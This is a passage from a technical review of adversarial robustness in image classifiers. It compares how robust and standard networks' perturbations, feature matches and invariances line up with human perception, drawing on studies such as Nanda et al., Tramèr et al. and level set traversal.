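Metamers test whether people also overlook differences that don't affect a network's response. Gaziv and colleagues instead tested whether people notice the changes that do affect a robust network's response. At an L2 budget of 30, changes computed with a robust ResNet-50 disrupted about 90% of people's answers, while changes computed with a standard network had almost no effect.

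The robust network could also steer people towards a chosen category. When the search raised the network's score for one of the eight other categories, people picked that category about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 11%. Blending in part of a real photograph from the chosen category, within the same budget, had no effect. The result did not depend on familiar source images:

| Source images | Share of answers naming the chosen category |
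|---|---|
| Photographs from the same collection as the training images | 60% |
| Photographs of the same nine categories from elsewhere | 51% |
| Arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media | 55% |
| Random noise | 70% |

The last row also shows a weakness of the naming test. The images that began as noise scored highest, although for some categories they often did not look convincing. Participants choose among nine animals, so they can pick the right one from very little visual information.

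In a version of the experiment very close to feature matching, Gaziv and colleagues averaged the representations of 60 photographs for each of nine new kinds of animal, then altered source images so that their representations approached one of these averages. People again tended to report the intended animal, though less often than when the search used class scores. So a bounded move towards a representation in a robust network can change what people say they see, even for categories that are not among the network's classes. However, each target was an average, so it specified a kind of animal but not the pose or setting of any single photograph.

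The changes still had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as those of a second robust network trained in the same way. Changes made using a network with a training budget of 1 affected people less than those made using a network with a budget of 3, and a budget of 10 brought no further gain. Networks trained with the L-infinity norm steered people much less effectively than those trained with L2.

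Some attacks designed only to fool networks also change how people classify images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people often misclassify attacked images from CIFAR-10. When that happens, the original label no longer describes what people see, and a network's answer may be marked wrong even though it matches theirs. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so this may be less common with larger photographs.

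In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used a robust ResNet-50 to make pictures easier to recognise. They altered photographs of 16 kinds of animal to raise the network's score for the correct animal, then showed each picture for only 17 milliseconds. People correctly named 75% of the original photographs and 84% of those altered with an L2 budget of 20. Three ordinary image-enhancement tools changed the pictures by more than 20 on average but did not significantly improve accuracy.

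The altered pictures also helped beginners learn. In one task, people learned to distinguish four moth species, starting with easy, strongly enhanced photographs and moving on to harder, unaltered ones. They scored 60% on new unaltered photographs, while people trained on ordinary photographs scored 47%. For four kinds of skin lesion, the scores were 47% and 38%. Easier pictures account for part of the gain, but enhancement alone raised the scores to 58% for moths and 45% for lesions. The network must therefore have strengthened features that people could find and use in real photographs.

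Raising a class score can also remove image content. When large changes were allowed, pictures of benign moles all tended to become smooth, uniform blobs. This makes the difference from melanoma clear but hides how much real moles vary, and a naming test would not detect that loss.

### A search that people steer

In all these experiments, the computer finishes the image before anyone sees it. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses people's answers to guide the search while it runs. It starts with a photograph and changes it along directions taken from a robust ResNet-50 trained with an L2 budget of 3. After each answer, it makes a new image that is easier or harder to distinguish from the original.

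To find the directions, Kamao and colleagues ran 1,000 photographs through the network. At an early, a middle and the penultimate layer, they recorded how strongly each pair of channels was active together, summed over all positions:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

where Fᵢₖ is the activation of channel i at position k. These sums describe textures well because they discard where things are. A statistical method called independent component analysis then reduced the sums to a few directions along which photographs vary, and the experiment used three for each layer.

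Eight people saw an original and an altered picture in random order, followed by a repeat of one of them, and said which one had been repeated. Two correct answers in a row made the next change smaller, and one mistake made it larger. This rule settles on the size of change that a person detects about 71% of the time. Each person completed 1,350 trials, covering changes both ways along every direction and at three distances from the centre of gaze.

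People were least sensitive to changes based on the early layer. The just-detectable images for that layer differed most from the originals in contrast, local structure and LPIPS. Changes based on the penultimate layer were generally the easiest to detect for their size, and their visibility depended less on their position in the visual field. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the robust network's early layers align less well with human vision than its late ones.

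The metamer experiments, in which early layers did well and late layers badly, measure something different from Kamao and colleagues' test, so the results need not conflict. An early-layer metamer is easy to name because it is nearly a copy of the photograph, even if the layer responds to details that people hardly notice. Such a layer does badly in Kamao and colleagues' test because changes that are large for the network are hard for people to see. A late layer can do well in their test by responding to changes that people see, while still ignoring other things that people need to name an object.

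In this method, people's answers determine only how far the image moves. The network supplies the directions, and each one changes its activations by design. The search therefore can't find a change that people see but that leaves the activations the same, which is what a misleading match requires.

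## Can a robust network be matched by an image that looks unrelated?

Nothing in the searches described so far steered them away from images resembling the target, so they could easily have missed unrelated images that match it. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) looked for such images directly in *Exploring Representational Alignment with Human Perception Using Identically Represented Inputs* (also titled *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*). On a robust ResNet-50, they found pictures that look nothing like the target but whose representations they report are very similar to the target's. This is good evidence that two pictures can match without looking alike. It isn't conclusive, because they gave no figure for how close the matches were and scored the pictures with a computed metric rather than human judgments.

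### Three ways to search for a match

Each search starts from random noise x₀ and uses gradient descent to minimise

‖R(x) − R(xₜ)‖₂ / ‖R(xₜ)‖₂ + λP(x)

The fraction is the relative distance to the target's representation. P(x), the regulariser, expresses a preference about how the image should look, and λ sets how much that preference counts. Nanda and colleagues compared three kinds of search:

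- A free search has no regulariser. Engstrom and colleagues used this kind, and so did Feather and colleagues in their main experiments.
- A human-leaning search penalises images that look unnatural, as Mahendran and Vedaldi did with their smoothness penalty.
- An adversarial search rewards dissimilarity, as measured by LPIPS. The loss falls as the image's LPIPS distance from the target grows.

On a standard ResNet-50, the free and adversarial searches produced pictures that looked much more like the starting noise than the target. The human-leaning search added some of the target's colour patterns. On a robust ResNet-50, the free and human-leaning searches produced pictures that resembled the target, but the adversarial search did not.

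This helps to explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether the late layers of standard networks treat images much as people do. The studies that found they do used human-leaning searches, in which a regulariser favours natural-looking images. Where the representation leaves part of an image undetermined, the regulariser fills it with something natural-looking, and the result is wrongly attributed to the network.

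### What people saw in the free matches

Nanda and colleagues showed free matches to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each survey had 100 images, plus a few with obvious answers to catch inattentive workers. Workers chose between the target and the starting noise in the forced-choice task, and among three candidate targets in the matching task, where guessing would be right a third of the time. In the harder version of the matching task, the three targets were ImageNet photographs that people had judged to be similar.

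| Network | Training | Chose the target over the noise | Assigned to the right target | Right target among similar ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Robust | 99.5% | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Robust | 93.2% | 96.0% | 87.8% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | Robust | 95.5% | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Standard | 5.3% | 38.4% | – |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Standard | 0.0% | 33.3% | – |
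| VGG16, ImageNet | Standard | 0.0% | about 34% | – |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | Robust | 98.7% | 97.6% | – |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Robust | 96.0% | 97.5% | – |
| InceptionV3, CIFAR-10 | Robust | 82.0% | 84.5% | – |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Robust | 38.8% | 55.4% | – |

The standard networks score near 0% rather than 50% in the forced choice because their matched pictures still look like noise. Their scores in the matching task are close to guessing, so people could find almost nothing in the pictures to tell them which target was the right one.

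These results are for targets that are photographs. The researchers also tried targets made of random noise, and people did much worse:

| Robust ImageNet network | Photographs as targets | Darker noise as targets | Lighter noise as targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.5% | 70.7% | 93.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 93.2% | 28.7% | 65.1% |
| VGG16 | 95.5% | 29.8% | 46.9% |

Comparing one patch of noise with another is hard, and the scores varied widely (the ResNet-18 figure for darker noise has a spread of 34 points either way). The task, rather than the networks, may therefore explain some of the drop. Still, a score of 29% means people usually thought the matched image was closer to the starting noise than to the target, so a robust network's free matches don't reliably resemble every kind of target.

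### Why people can pick the target but not name it

Feather and colleagues found that people had more trouble naming images matched at the late layers of robust networks than naming photographs. This is compatible with a forced-choice score of 99.5%, because choosing between a photograph and noise takes much less information than choosing among 16 categories.

Suppose every matched picture keeps the target's rough colours and layout, but only 40% keep a recognisable object. People would pick the target over noise every time. In the naming task they would get those 40% right and guess on the rest, scoring 40% + 60%/16, or about 44%.

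The harder matching task rules out the crudest version of this explanation. If workers either knew the answer or guessed among three options, a score of 97.1% means they knew it for about 96% of the pictures. Nearly all the pictures must therefore contain something that distinguishes the target from two similar photographs. That could be the object itself, or just the position of a dark patch or the background colour.

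The viewing conditions also differed. The workers could see the target and compare details at their own pace, while Feather and colleagues' participants saw each image only briefly, without the original photograph. Nanda and colleagues describe passing their test as necessary but not sufficient for a network to agree with human perception.

### Robust networks whose free matches fail

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee that even free matches resemble their targets. To score networks without running a survey each time, Nanda and colleagues let LPIPS make the forced choice. Their alignment score is the share of matched images for which

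LPIPS(x, xₜ) < LPIPS(x, x₀)

The score was 0.25% for a VGG16 trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 1. People chose the target more often, 38.8% of the time, but they still thought most of the pictures looked more like the starting noise.

On CIFAR-10, VGG16 did worse than the other architectures under every robust training method in the study. This gap didn't appear on ImageNet or on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small photographs with 100 classes, so it must depend on the combination of VGG16 and CIFAR-10 rather than on the architecture alone.

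The study concludes that convolutional networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, tend to give more human-like matches. But these connections also make it easier for gradients to travel back to the pixels, so a search on a ResNet may simply get closer to the target's representation than one on a VGG16. Separating the two explanations would require comparing how close the searches got on each architecture.

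Ordinary data augmentation, which trains a network on rotated, blurred or otherwise altered copies of its images, also helped in some cases. It greatly improved the scores of robust ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and it never did significant harm. The ImageNet networks in this comparison were trained with a faster approximation of adversarial training and an L-infinity budget of 4/255, so they are not the ones in the survey.

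The evidence on contrastive training is mixed. SimCLR, a common contrastive method, uses no labels and trains a network to represent two altered copies of the same photograph similarly and different photographs differently. Without adversarial training, SimCLR networks scored better than networks trained on labels. With adversarial training, the results differ between two versions of the study. One reports that networks trained on labels did much better, while the version with the adversarial search concludes that residual networks with robust contrastive training learn the most human-like invariances, so it would be unwise to rely on either ranking.

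Nanda and colleagues also suggest using the alignment score to check claims of robustness. They compared ResNet-18s trained with plain adversarial training, with two of its variants (TRADES and MART), and with k-WTA, a defence that keeps only the strongest activations in each layer. The k-WTA network had the lowest alignment, and other researchers had already broken that defence with stronger attacks. The score did identify a weak defence, but perhaps only because the search failed to find matches. Feature matching follows the usual gradients, which are a poor guide to how a k-WTA network behaves.

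### Typical matches and worst cases

When Nanda and colleagues switched from the free search to the adversarial one, the alignment score of the robust ImageNet ResNet-50 fell from 51% to 14%. They conclude that, in every network they tested, an adversarial search can almost always find invariances that people don't share.

The free search measures how often a match found by gradient descent resembles its target, while the adversarial search looks for the match that resembles the target least. If the adversarial search finds even one unrelated image, a match doesn't have to resemble its target, no matter how many of the free matches do.

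Robustness researchers already make this distinction for labels. They judge a classifier by the worst change of a given size, so they wouldn't call it robust just because random noise of size 3 rarely changes its answers. The free matching experiments used the more lenient standard for robust representations.

The toy images made of three numbers (a, b, c) show how the adversarial search can succeed. The robust model's representation doesn't depend on c, so a free search leaves c at 0, although the target's c is 1. If a regulariser in the loss also rewards distance from the target, the search can lower c to −1 or beyond while a stays at the target's value, which moves the image further from the target and keeps the match exact. A ResNet-50's representation also stays the same for very small steps in nearly all independent directions, so the regulariser has many directions in which to change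 the image.

A companion study found an even larger gap between typical and worst cases. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, used a second network as the judge. They matched images to CIFAR-10 photographs in one ResNet-18, then measured how similar the second network's representations of the photographs and the matched images were. Their score is CKA, which runs from 0 to 1. For the adversarial version, they minimised

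‖R₁(x) − R₁(xₜ)‖₂ − ‖R₂(x) − R₂(xₜ)‖₂

so that the image would match the target in network 1 and differ from it as much as possible in network 2. The two networks in each pair had the same architecture and training, and differed only in their random starting weights. The ranges cover both choices of which network does the matching.

| Pair of ResNet-18s | Typical matches | Worst-case matches |
|---|---|---|
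| Both standard | 0.56 to 0.61 | 0.06 to 0.09 |
| Both robust (L2 budget of 1) | 0.93 to 0.94 | 0.08 to 0.10 |

Adversarial training greatly improved the typical score but hardly changed the worst-case score. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues did not use the worst-case score in the rest of their paper because it was low for every pair and so did not help them compare models. It is still the relevant score for the claim that images must look alike if the network matches them.

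Robust training made it harder to find images on which two networks disagree. In a related test, the image had to change by an average L2 distance of about 17 before two robust networks disagreed in this way, compared with about 9 for two standard networks. Because the second network measures the similarity, a low score shows only that this network represents the image differently. The image could still look like the target to a person.

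### How close were the matches?

An unrelated-looking image is a counterexample only if its representation closely matches the target's. Nanda and colleagues state that all their searches produce representations very similar to the target's, but they don't report a similarity threshold, the number of steps or the value of λ. These omissions matter more for the adversarial search than for the free one, because the adversarial loss also falls when the image looks less like the target, so it can fall even while the match gets worse.

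A short calculation shows when the second way pays. Suppose that accepting a relative distance of t from the target's representation allows at most ct of extra LPIPS distance. Compared with an exact match, the loss then changes by at least

t − λct = t(1 − λc)

This is positive if λ is less than 1/c, so the search gains nothing by giving up an exact match. If λ is greater, a worse match may lower the loss. We can't tell which case applies without λ and c, or the final distances. The loss used by Nanda, Speicher and colleagues could also favor a worse match, because it weights the two networks equally and the second distance has no upper limit.

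A match doesn't have to be exact to count, because Engstrom and colleagues' claim was about representations that are close. The claim would fail if an unrelated image came as close to the target as the free matches do. The most useful check would be to report the distances for both searches, along with the average distance between random pairs of photographs. The counterexample would be strong if both searches ended at 2% of that average, but weak if free matches ended at 2% and adversarial ones at 40%.

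Different images can match exactly because most systems shrink large photographs before a network processes them, which discards detail. *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) uses this to construct pairs of images for models that answer questions about pictures. The two full-size images have different correct answers, but they are identical once the system has shrunk them. Adversarial training can't separate such a pair, because the network receives the same pixels both times. But the two images are still closely related, since they share everything that survives shrinking.

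### Did the search find an unrelated image or a flaw in LPIPS?

People judged only the free matches. The drop from 51% to 14% was measured only with LPIPS, which the adversarial search was optimising. Even without that optimisation, LPIPS rated far fewer of these images as similar to their targets than people did.

If LPIPS chose the target for 51% of the pictures that resembled it, in both searches, and for none of the others, a score of 14% would mean that about 27% of the adversarial matches resembled the target (14 divided by 51). But this assumes that LPIPS is wrong equally often in both searches, and a search that rewards LPIPS distance favors images that LPIPS gets wrong.

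Such mistakes are easy to find. In *E-LPIPS*, Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) made barely visible changes to photographs, chosen to maximize the LPIPS distance. With the VGG16 version of LPIPS, the altered copies were 3.1 times as far from their originals as two different photographs in the collection are on average. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) raised the LPIPS distance above 0.5 for nearly all the photographs in a 100-class subset of ImageNet by changing each pixel value by at most 0.05, or about 13 grey levels. Earlier work had treated 0.5 as a level at which people notice a difference.

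*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) comes closest to the comparison behind the alignment score. Its attack starts with a reference image and two others, one of which the metric rates as more similar to the reference. Imperceptible changes to that image can reverse the metric's ranking without changing people's judgment.

The adversarial search could therefore have reproduced the target, as a free search does, and covered it with a faint pattern that raises the LPIPS distance. This should be easier on a robust network, because a faint pattern can leave the robust representation, and so the match, almost unchanged. On a standard network, the same pattern could ruin the match. A low LPIPS-based score is therefore weaker evidence against a robust network than against a standard one.

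The printed pictures are the main evidence against this explanation. Nanda and colleagues show adversarial matches for the robust ResNet-50 and describe them as looking nothing like the target. That description would not fit a faint pattern over a visible target. So at least some of the matches are probably unrelated to their targets, but the 14% is not a reliable estimate of how many.

A newer metric would not necessarily solve the problem. According to *LipSim* (2023), an L2 change of only 1 raises the average DreamSim distance between a photograph and its altered copy from 0 to about 0.6, a large value on that scale. Metrics designed to resist such attacks do better:

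- E-LPIPS averages LPIPS over many random shifts, flips, colour changes and reductions in size. The attack that pushed LPIPS to 3.1 times the average distance between photographs got E-LPIPS only to 0.63 times.
- R-LPIPS fits the metric to human judgements with adversarial training. Its values stayed well below 0.5 even when the attack targeted R-LPIPS itself.
- The robust CLIP models of Croce and colleagues can also serve as metrics. In a test that used altered photographs of landmarks to search for other pictures of the same place, the standard CLIP and DreamSim failed almost completely, while the robust CLIP models kept part of their accuracy.

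But a robust metric is built from a network trained to ignore faint patterns, and it may also ignore some of the same visible content as the network being tested. If it does, it will rate an unrelated image as similar. Showing the adversarial matches to people would avoid both problems. This experiment would be fairly cheap because the surveys already existed and took most workers less than 20 minutes.

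### Changing the picture while the label stays put

A later study searched for unrelated images in a way that doesn't rely on a perceptual metric, but it held less fixed. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, kept only a network's confidence in one class constant. They start with a photograph, such as a goose, and move it towards a photograph from another class, such as a Scottish terrier, while the network continues to classify it as a goose. Their method, level set traversal, repeats these steps:

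1. Compute the difference Δ between the terrier photograph and the current image.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss on the class "goose". Small steps at right angles to g leave that loss, and so the network's confidence in the class, almost unchanged.
3. Remove the part of Δ that lies along g, which leaves Δ − g(g·Δ)/‖g‖².
4. Move the image a fraction of the way along what remains, and add a small correction that raises the confidence again.
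5. Stop if the confidence has fallen too far below its original value.

Balasubramanian and colleagues gradually changed one ImageNet photograph to look like another, for every pairing of five photographs, on a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. In both networks, the final image was almost indistinguishable from the second photograph, yet the network's confidence in the first photograph's class remained high. With the robust network, faint traces of the first photograph were sometimes visible. Confidence also remained high along the straight-line blend between the first photograph and the final image.

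An image that looks like a terrier but gets the label "goose" is also an ordinary adversarial example for the terrier photograph. Robust networks still misclassify many attacked images, so it isn't surprising that such images exist. The traversal also shows that the region the network confidently labels "goose" is connected and stretches from a real goose to pictures that people would put in entirely different classes.

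This doesn't show that the final image matches the goose's representation, because keeping the confidence fixed constrains only one number, while matching a ResNet-50's penultimate layer constrains 2,048.

The same idea could in principle work for a representation. Instead of removing the part of Δ along one gradient, the search would remove every part that changes any of the 2,048 features. If Δ pointed in a random direction, about 99% of its length would survive, because the features restrict only 2,048 of 150,528 dimensions. But the difference between a goose and a terrier is far from random and probably contains much of what the features respond to. The directions to avoid also change as the search alters the image. The success of the one-condition version therefore doesn't establish how far this search could get on a robust network, which would have to be tested.

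Limiting what the altered image can contain is another way to avoid depending on a perceptual metric. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) does this with encoders similar to CLIP and with DINOv3, which was trained on images alone. It changes only a small part of a blank canvas, and the result can still be similar enough in representation to retrieve a chosen target. A nearly blank image cannot contain most of a photograph's content, so it is unrelated to the target by construction. If a robust ResNet-50 could be matched in the same way, the distance between the two representations would be enough to establish the counterexample, without LPIPS or a survey.

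## Does robustness make a network ignore changes that matter?

In level set traversal, a picture turns from a goose into a terrier while the network's confidence in "goose" stays high. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call such a picture an invariance-based adversarial example, meaning that people see different content but the network's answer stays the same. In an ordinary adversarial example, the answer changes while people see the same content. Adversarial training targets only the ordinary kind and could make the invariance-based kind more common, since a network that learns to disregard small changes may also disregard some that matter to people.

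Let O(x) be the label people give an image x, and G(x) what the network computes for it. An image x* is an invariance-based adversarial example for x if

G(x*) = G(x) and O(x*) ≠ O(x)

Jacobsen and colleagues let G be the activations of any layer, the class scores or the final label. If G is only the final label and the change has no size limit, examples are trivial to find, because any terrier photograph that the network labels a goose would count. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) therefore covers only changes within a norm bound.

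### Keeping the class scores fixed

The 2018 study uses a network that discards no information until its last step. It turns an image's pixel values into a list of equally many numbers, and running it backwards recovers the image exactly. The first numbers in the list, z_s, are the class scores (1,000 of them for ImageNet). The network doesn't use the rest, z_n, for classification. Its error rate on ImageNet is 29.5%, close to ResNet-18's 30.4%.

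To build an example from two images A and B, Jacobsen and colleagues:

1. run A through the network and keep its class scores, z_s;
2. run B through the network and keep its remaining numbers, z_n;
3. join the two lists and run the network backwards.

The resulting picture has exactly A's class scores but looks like B. This worked on both ImageNet and MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The method needs no search, so a weak optimiser can't make it fail.

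The class scores are a tiny share of the list, so it is no surprise that the other numbers determine most of the picture. But they also determine which object people see. A second classifier, trained only on z_n, predicted the class even better than the network's own scores did. Jacobsen and colleagues explain this by splitting the information that an image x carries about its label y:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

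The first term on the right is the information the scores contain about the label, and the second is the information the other numbers add. Standard training increases the first term. Once the scores predict the training labels, using more evidence of the class does not help the network.

Their remedy is to train a second classifier to read the label from z_n while training the network to make that classifier fail. After this training, swapping z_n changed a digit's style but not which digit it was. In another test, every training digit contained a single pixel whose position revealed the class. When the researchers removed that pixel from the test images, the invertible network's error rate was 57% with standard training and 35% with the new method.

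None of these networks had adversarial training, so the results don't show that robustness causes the problem. The results also concern only class scores. Jacobsen and colleagues produced similar images by gradient descent on an ordinary ResNet-152, but they again matched the 1,000 class scores, not the larger representation that precedes them.

### Digits that change within the budget

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple network that is robust but misses visible changes. It turns each pixel of a digit fully black or fully white before classifying it. Most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so changes of less than about half the brightness range rarely affect this network. But if someone turns a 1 into what people see as a 4 by drawing the extra strokes in a grey just below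 the threshold for white, the network turns those strokes black, like the background, and still classifies the digit as a 1.

To test real networks, the 2019 and 2020 studies made altered digits without using any network's gradients:

1. Take a test digit, such as an 8, and all the training digits with other labels.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize the training digits slightly, and find one that lies close to the 8 in pixel distance, such as a 3.
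3. Change the 8 towards this 3 as far as the budget allows.

One version limits how many pixels change (the L0 norm) but not by how much. It groups the differing pixels into clusters, tries different combinations of clusters and uses an image generator to find the result that looks most like a digit. Successful examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. The other version limits how much each pixel can change (the L-infinity norm) to 0.3 or 0.4, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

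Forty people labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. The table shows how many of 100 altered digits were given a new label by people, and how often each network agreed with people on those digits. Binary-ABS is a defence that turns pixels black or white. All the networks agreed with people on 99% of unaltered digits.

| Change allowed | Digits with a new label | Undefended network | Adversarially trained, L-infinity 0.3 | Adversarially trained, L2 of 2 | Binary-ABS |
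|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount | 55 | 80% | 56% | 27% | 47% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 21 | 33% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 37 | 51% | 16% | 19% | 8% |

The defended networks agreed with people less often than the undefended one in every row. But the percentages are based on few images (33% of 21 digits is seven), and the comparison depends on which undefended network is used. In the 2019 study, a different undefended network agreed with people on 54% of the digits in the first row and none in the second, so it had little or no advantage over several of the defences.

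Tramèr and colleagues obtained better evidence by training networks with the same architecture at L-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.4. Agreement with people fell as the budget rose, and even networks trained with small budgets agreed with people less than the undefended one did. A network trained at 0.2 was also more likely than an undefended one to miss changes of 0.3 or more, which are larger than its training budget, although it classified only 6% of digits correctly under an ordinary attack of size 0.3.

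The researchers also tested a network with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 can alter its correct answer. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. One of the researchers then altered 50 digits by hand within the same limit. People gave 88% of these a new label, and the network agreed with people on 12%. The guarantee holds, but it assumes that the original label stays correct for every change within that limit.

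### No budget rules out both mistakes

Tramèr and colleagues argue that this conflict is unavoidable when pixel distance defines which changes are small. For an image x with label y, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives it a different label in people's eyes:

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : people give x + Δ a label other than y }

Suppose x is a 3 and the nearest image with another label is x₂, a 5 at distance ε*. Suppose also that x₁, which people still call a 3, is further from x than x₂ is. With pixel distances such images are common, since moving a digit sideways changes many pixels. A training budget ε can then be too large or too small:

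- If ε is larger than ε*, the budget includes x₂. A network that answers "3" there disagrees with people. If it answers "5", it agrees with people but isn't robust within the budget.
- If ε is no larger than ε*, the budget excludes x₁. A network can be perfectly robust within the budget and still misclassify x₁.

One of the two kinds of error is certain only when the budget is too large. When the budget is too small, training just fails to prevent a mistake. A network that labelled every image as people do would make neither kind of error, although robust training with too large a budget would penalise it for its correct answer at x₂. The argument is therefore about training and testing with norm budgets, and doesn't prove that every network must fail.

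A better distance measure would solve the problem if it placed every image with the same label as x closer to x than any image with a different label. But anyone who had such a measure could store one example of each class and classify every new image by its nearest example. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding such a measure is as hard as the recognition task itself.

Networks trained with too large a budget still do well on ordinary test digits, partly because the data contain few images like x₂. Another reason is that some features predict the label even after large changes to the image, though people don't use them to recognize digits. For instance, the number of bright pixels doesn't define an 8, but it predicts 8s fairly well in MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues call such features overly robust.

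In one example task, the true label is the sign of a number that is always 0.5 or −0.5. A second number, 1 or −1, almost always has the same sign. An attacker who can change each number by up to 0.99 can reverse the first sign but not the second, so robust training favours the second number. A change of just over 0.5 to the first number then reverses the true label without affecting the network's answer. Features like the second number are the counterpart, in robust networks, of the faint patterns that standard networks use.

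### Training against both mistakes at once

If training data lack images like x₂, one can add some with correct labels. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, tried this on a small MNIST network. They found that the automatic method of Tramèr and colleagues doesn't assign correct labels to the digits it makes, so they asked ten people to label 500 of them and used the most common answer for each. Further training cut a standard network's accuracy on ordinary digits from 99.9% to 7.9% with the automatic labels and to 95.0% with people's labels. This problem doesn't affect the agreement rates in the earlier studies, which already used people's labels.

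The last column below gives accuracy on altered digits that Tramèr and colleagues made by hand.

| Training | Ordinary digits | Ordinary attack, 0.3 | Invariance-based examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then on invariance-based examples | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds at once, from a standard network | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

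Compared with adversarial training alone, training on both kinds of example at once raised the score on invariance-based examples by 13 points and lowered the score on ordinary attacks by 10. At one point during training the two scores reached 76% and 87%, close to the best in each column, but they fluctuated widely. These results suggest that much of the conflict comes from training on only one kind of example. The experiment used one small network and 500 added digits, so it is weak evidence about what larger networks could achieve.

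### From digits to photographs

The changes to the digits were about 20 to 25 times the usual L-infinity budget of 4/255 for ImageNet. Whether the same conflict arises on ImageNet depends on how ε* for a photograph compares with the training budget.

Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which changed the image by an L2 distance of 19. Replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry in another photograph changed it by 22. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. An L2 budget of 19 would therefore be too large for the first photograph, because it allows the object to be replaced. The common budget of 3 is much smaller. If replacing an object changes each colour value by about 0.34, the typical difference between two photographs, a budget of 3 covers only 26 pixels, or a patch about 5 pixels wide, and few photographs have a label that depends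 on so small a patch.

Changes smaller than pasting in a new object can also affect what people see. Gaziv and colleagues used a robust network to find changes of norm 30 that altered most people's answers, and the effect was similar when people saw the pictures for up to 800 milliseconds. But 30 is still ten times the usual training budget of 3, so for most ImageNet photographs, the known examples don't force a network trained with that budget to make either mistake.

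Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove a more general limit. However all possible n-by-n images are sorted into classes, in all but one class an L2 change on the order of √n can move nearly every image out of the class. The theorem applies to people's labels as well as to networks. But nearly all possible images are noise, so the theorem doesn't give ε* for a photograph.

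According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, common attacks on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 change about 10% of them so much that the original label no longer fits. A network that scored much above 90% on the attacked images would therefore have to keep labels that people reject. Some CIFAR-10 defences aim to withstand perturbations of up to 32/255, which Tramèr and colleagues consider large enough to turn one class into another.

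### How far a label extends

A network can also ignore more than its training budget requires. Balasubramanian and colleagues measured this by applying level set traversal to about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with five targets from other classes. The robust networks were trained with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. DeiT-S is a transformer. Distance in the table is the root-mean-square difference between the final image and its target.

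| Network | Distance from target, in grey levels | LPIPS distance from target | Confidence at the source | Average confidence over the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 2 | 0.002 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 7 | 0.057 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, standard | 3 | 0.024 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, robust | 12 | 0.219 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Robustness helped in that the traversal ended further from the target with robust networks, and the final images with the robust DeiT-S contained visible traces of the source.

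The last column covers blends of the source image and two of the final images made from it. The robust ResNet-50 stayed almost as confident in the source's class across these blends as it was on the source itself, while the standard one often lost confidence. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to changes far beyond the training budget, but the robust DeiT-S doesn't clearly follow this pattern. High confidence in a blend isn't always a mistake, because a picture that is one-third goose may still look like a goose to people.

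Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, found the opposite trend when they looked for images far from any photograph. They started from random noise and raised the probability of one class until it passed 90%, then measured how many dimensions the resulting images varied in:

d = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. If the variance is spread evenly over k directions and is zero elsewhere, d equals k. On CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values, d was about 3,060 for a standard network, about 250 for the most robust of the 18 networks, and about 10 for real photographs of one class. ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

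Robust networks therefore assign high confidence to a narrower range of images, but most of the images found this way still looked like noise. Only the most robust networks produced recognisable animals, and only for the classes with the lowest d. The 90% threshold may exaggerate the difference, since robust networks typically assign only 60 to 70% confidence to photographs they classify correctly. The two studies are compatible, because a network can assign the same label across a wider region around a photograph while assigning high confidence to fewer images elsewhere.

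### The same label with a different representation

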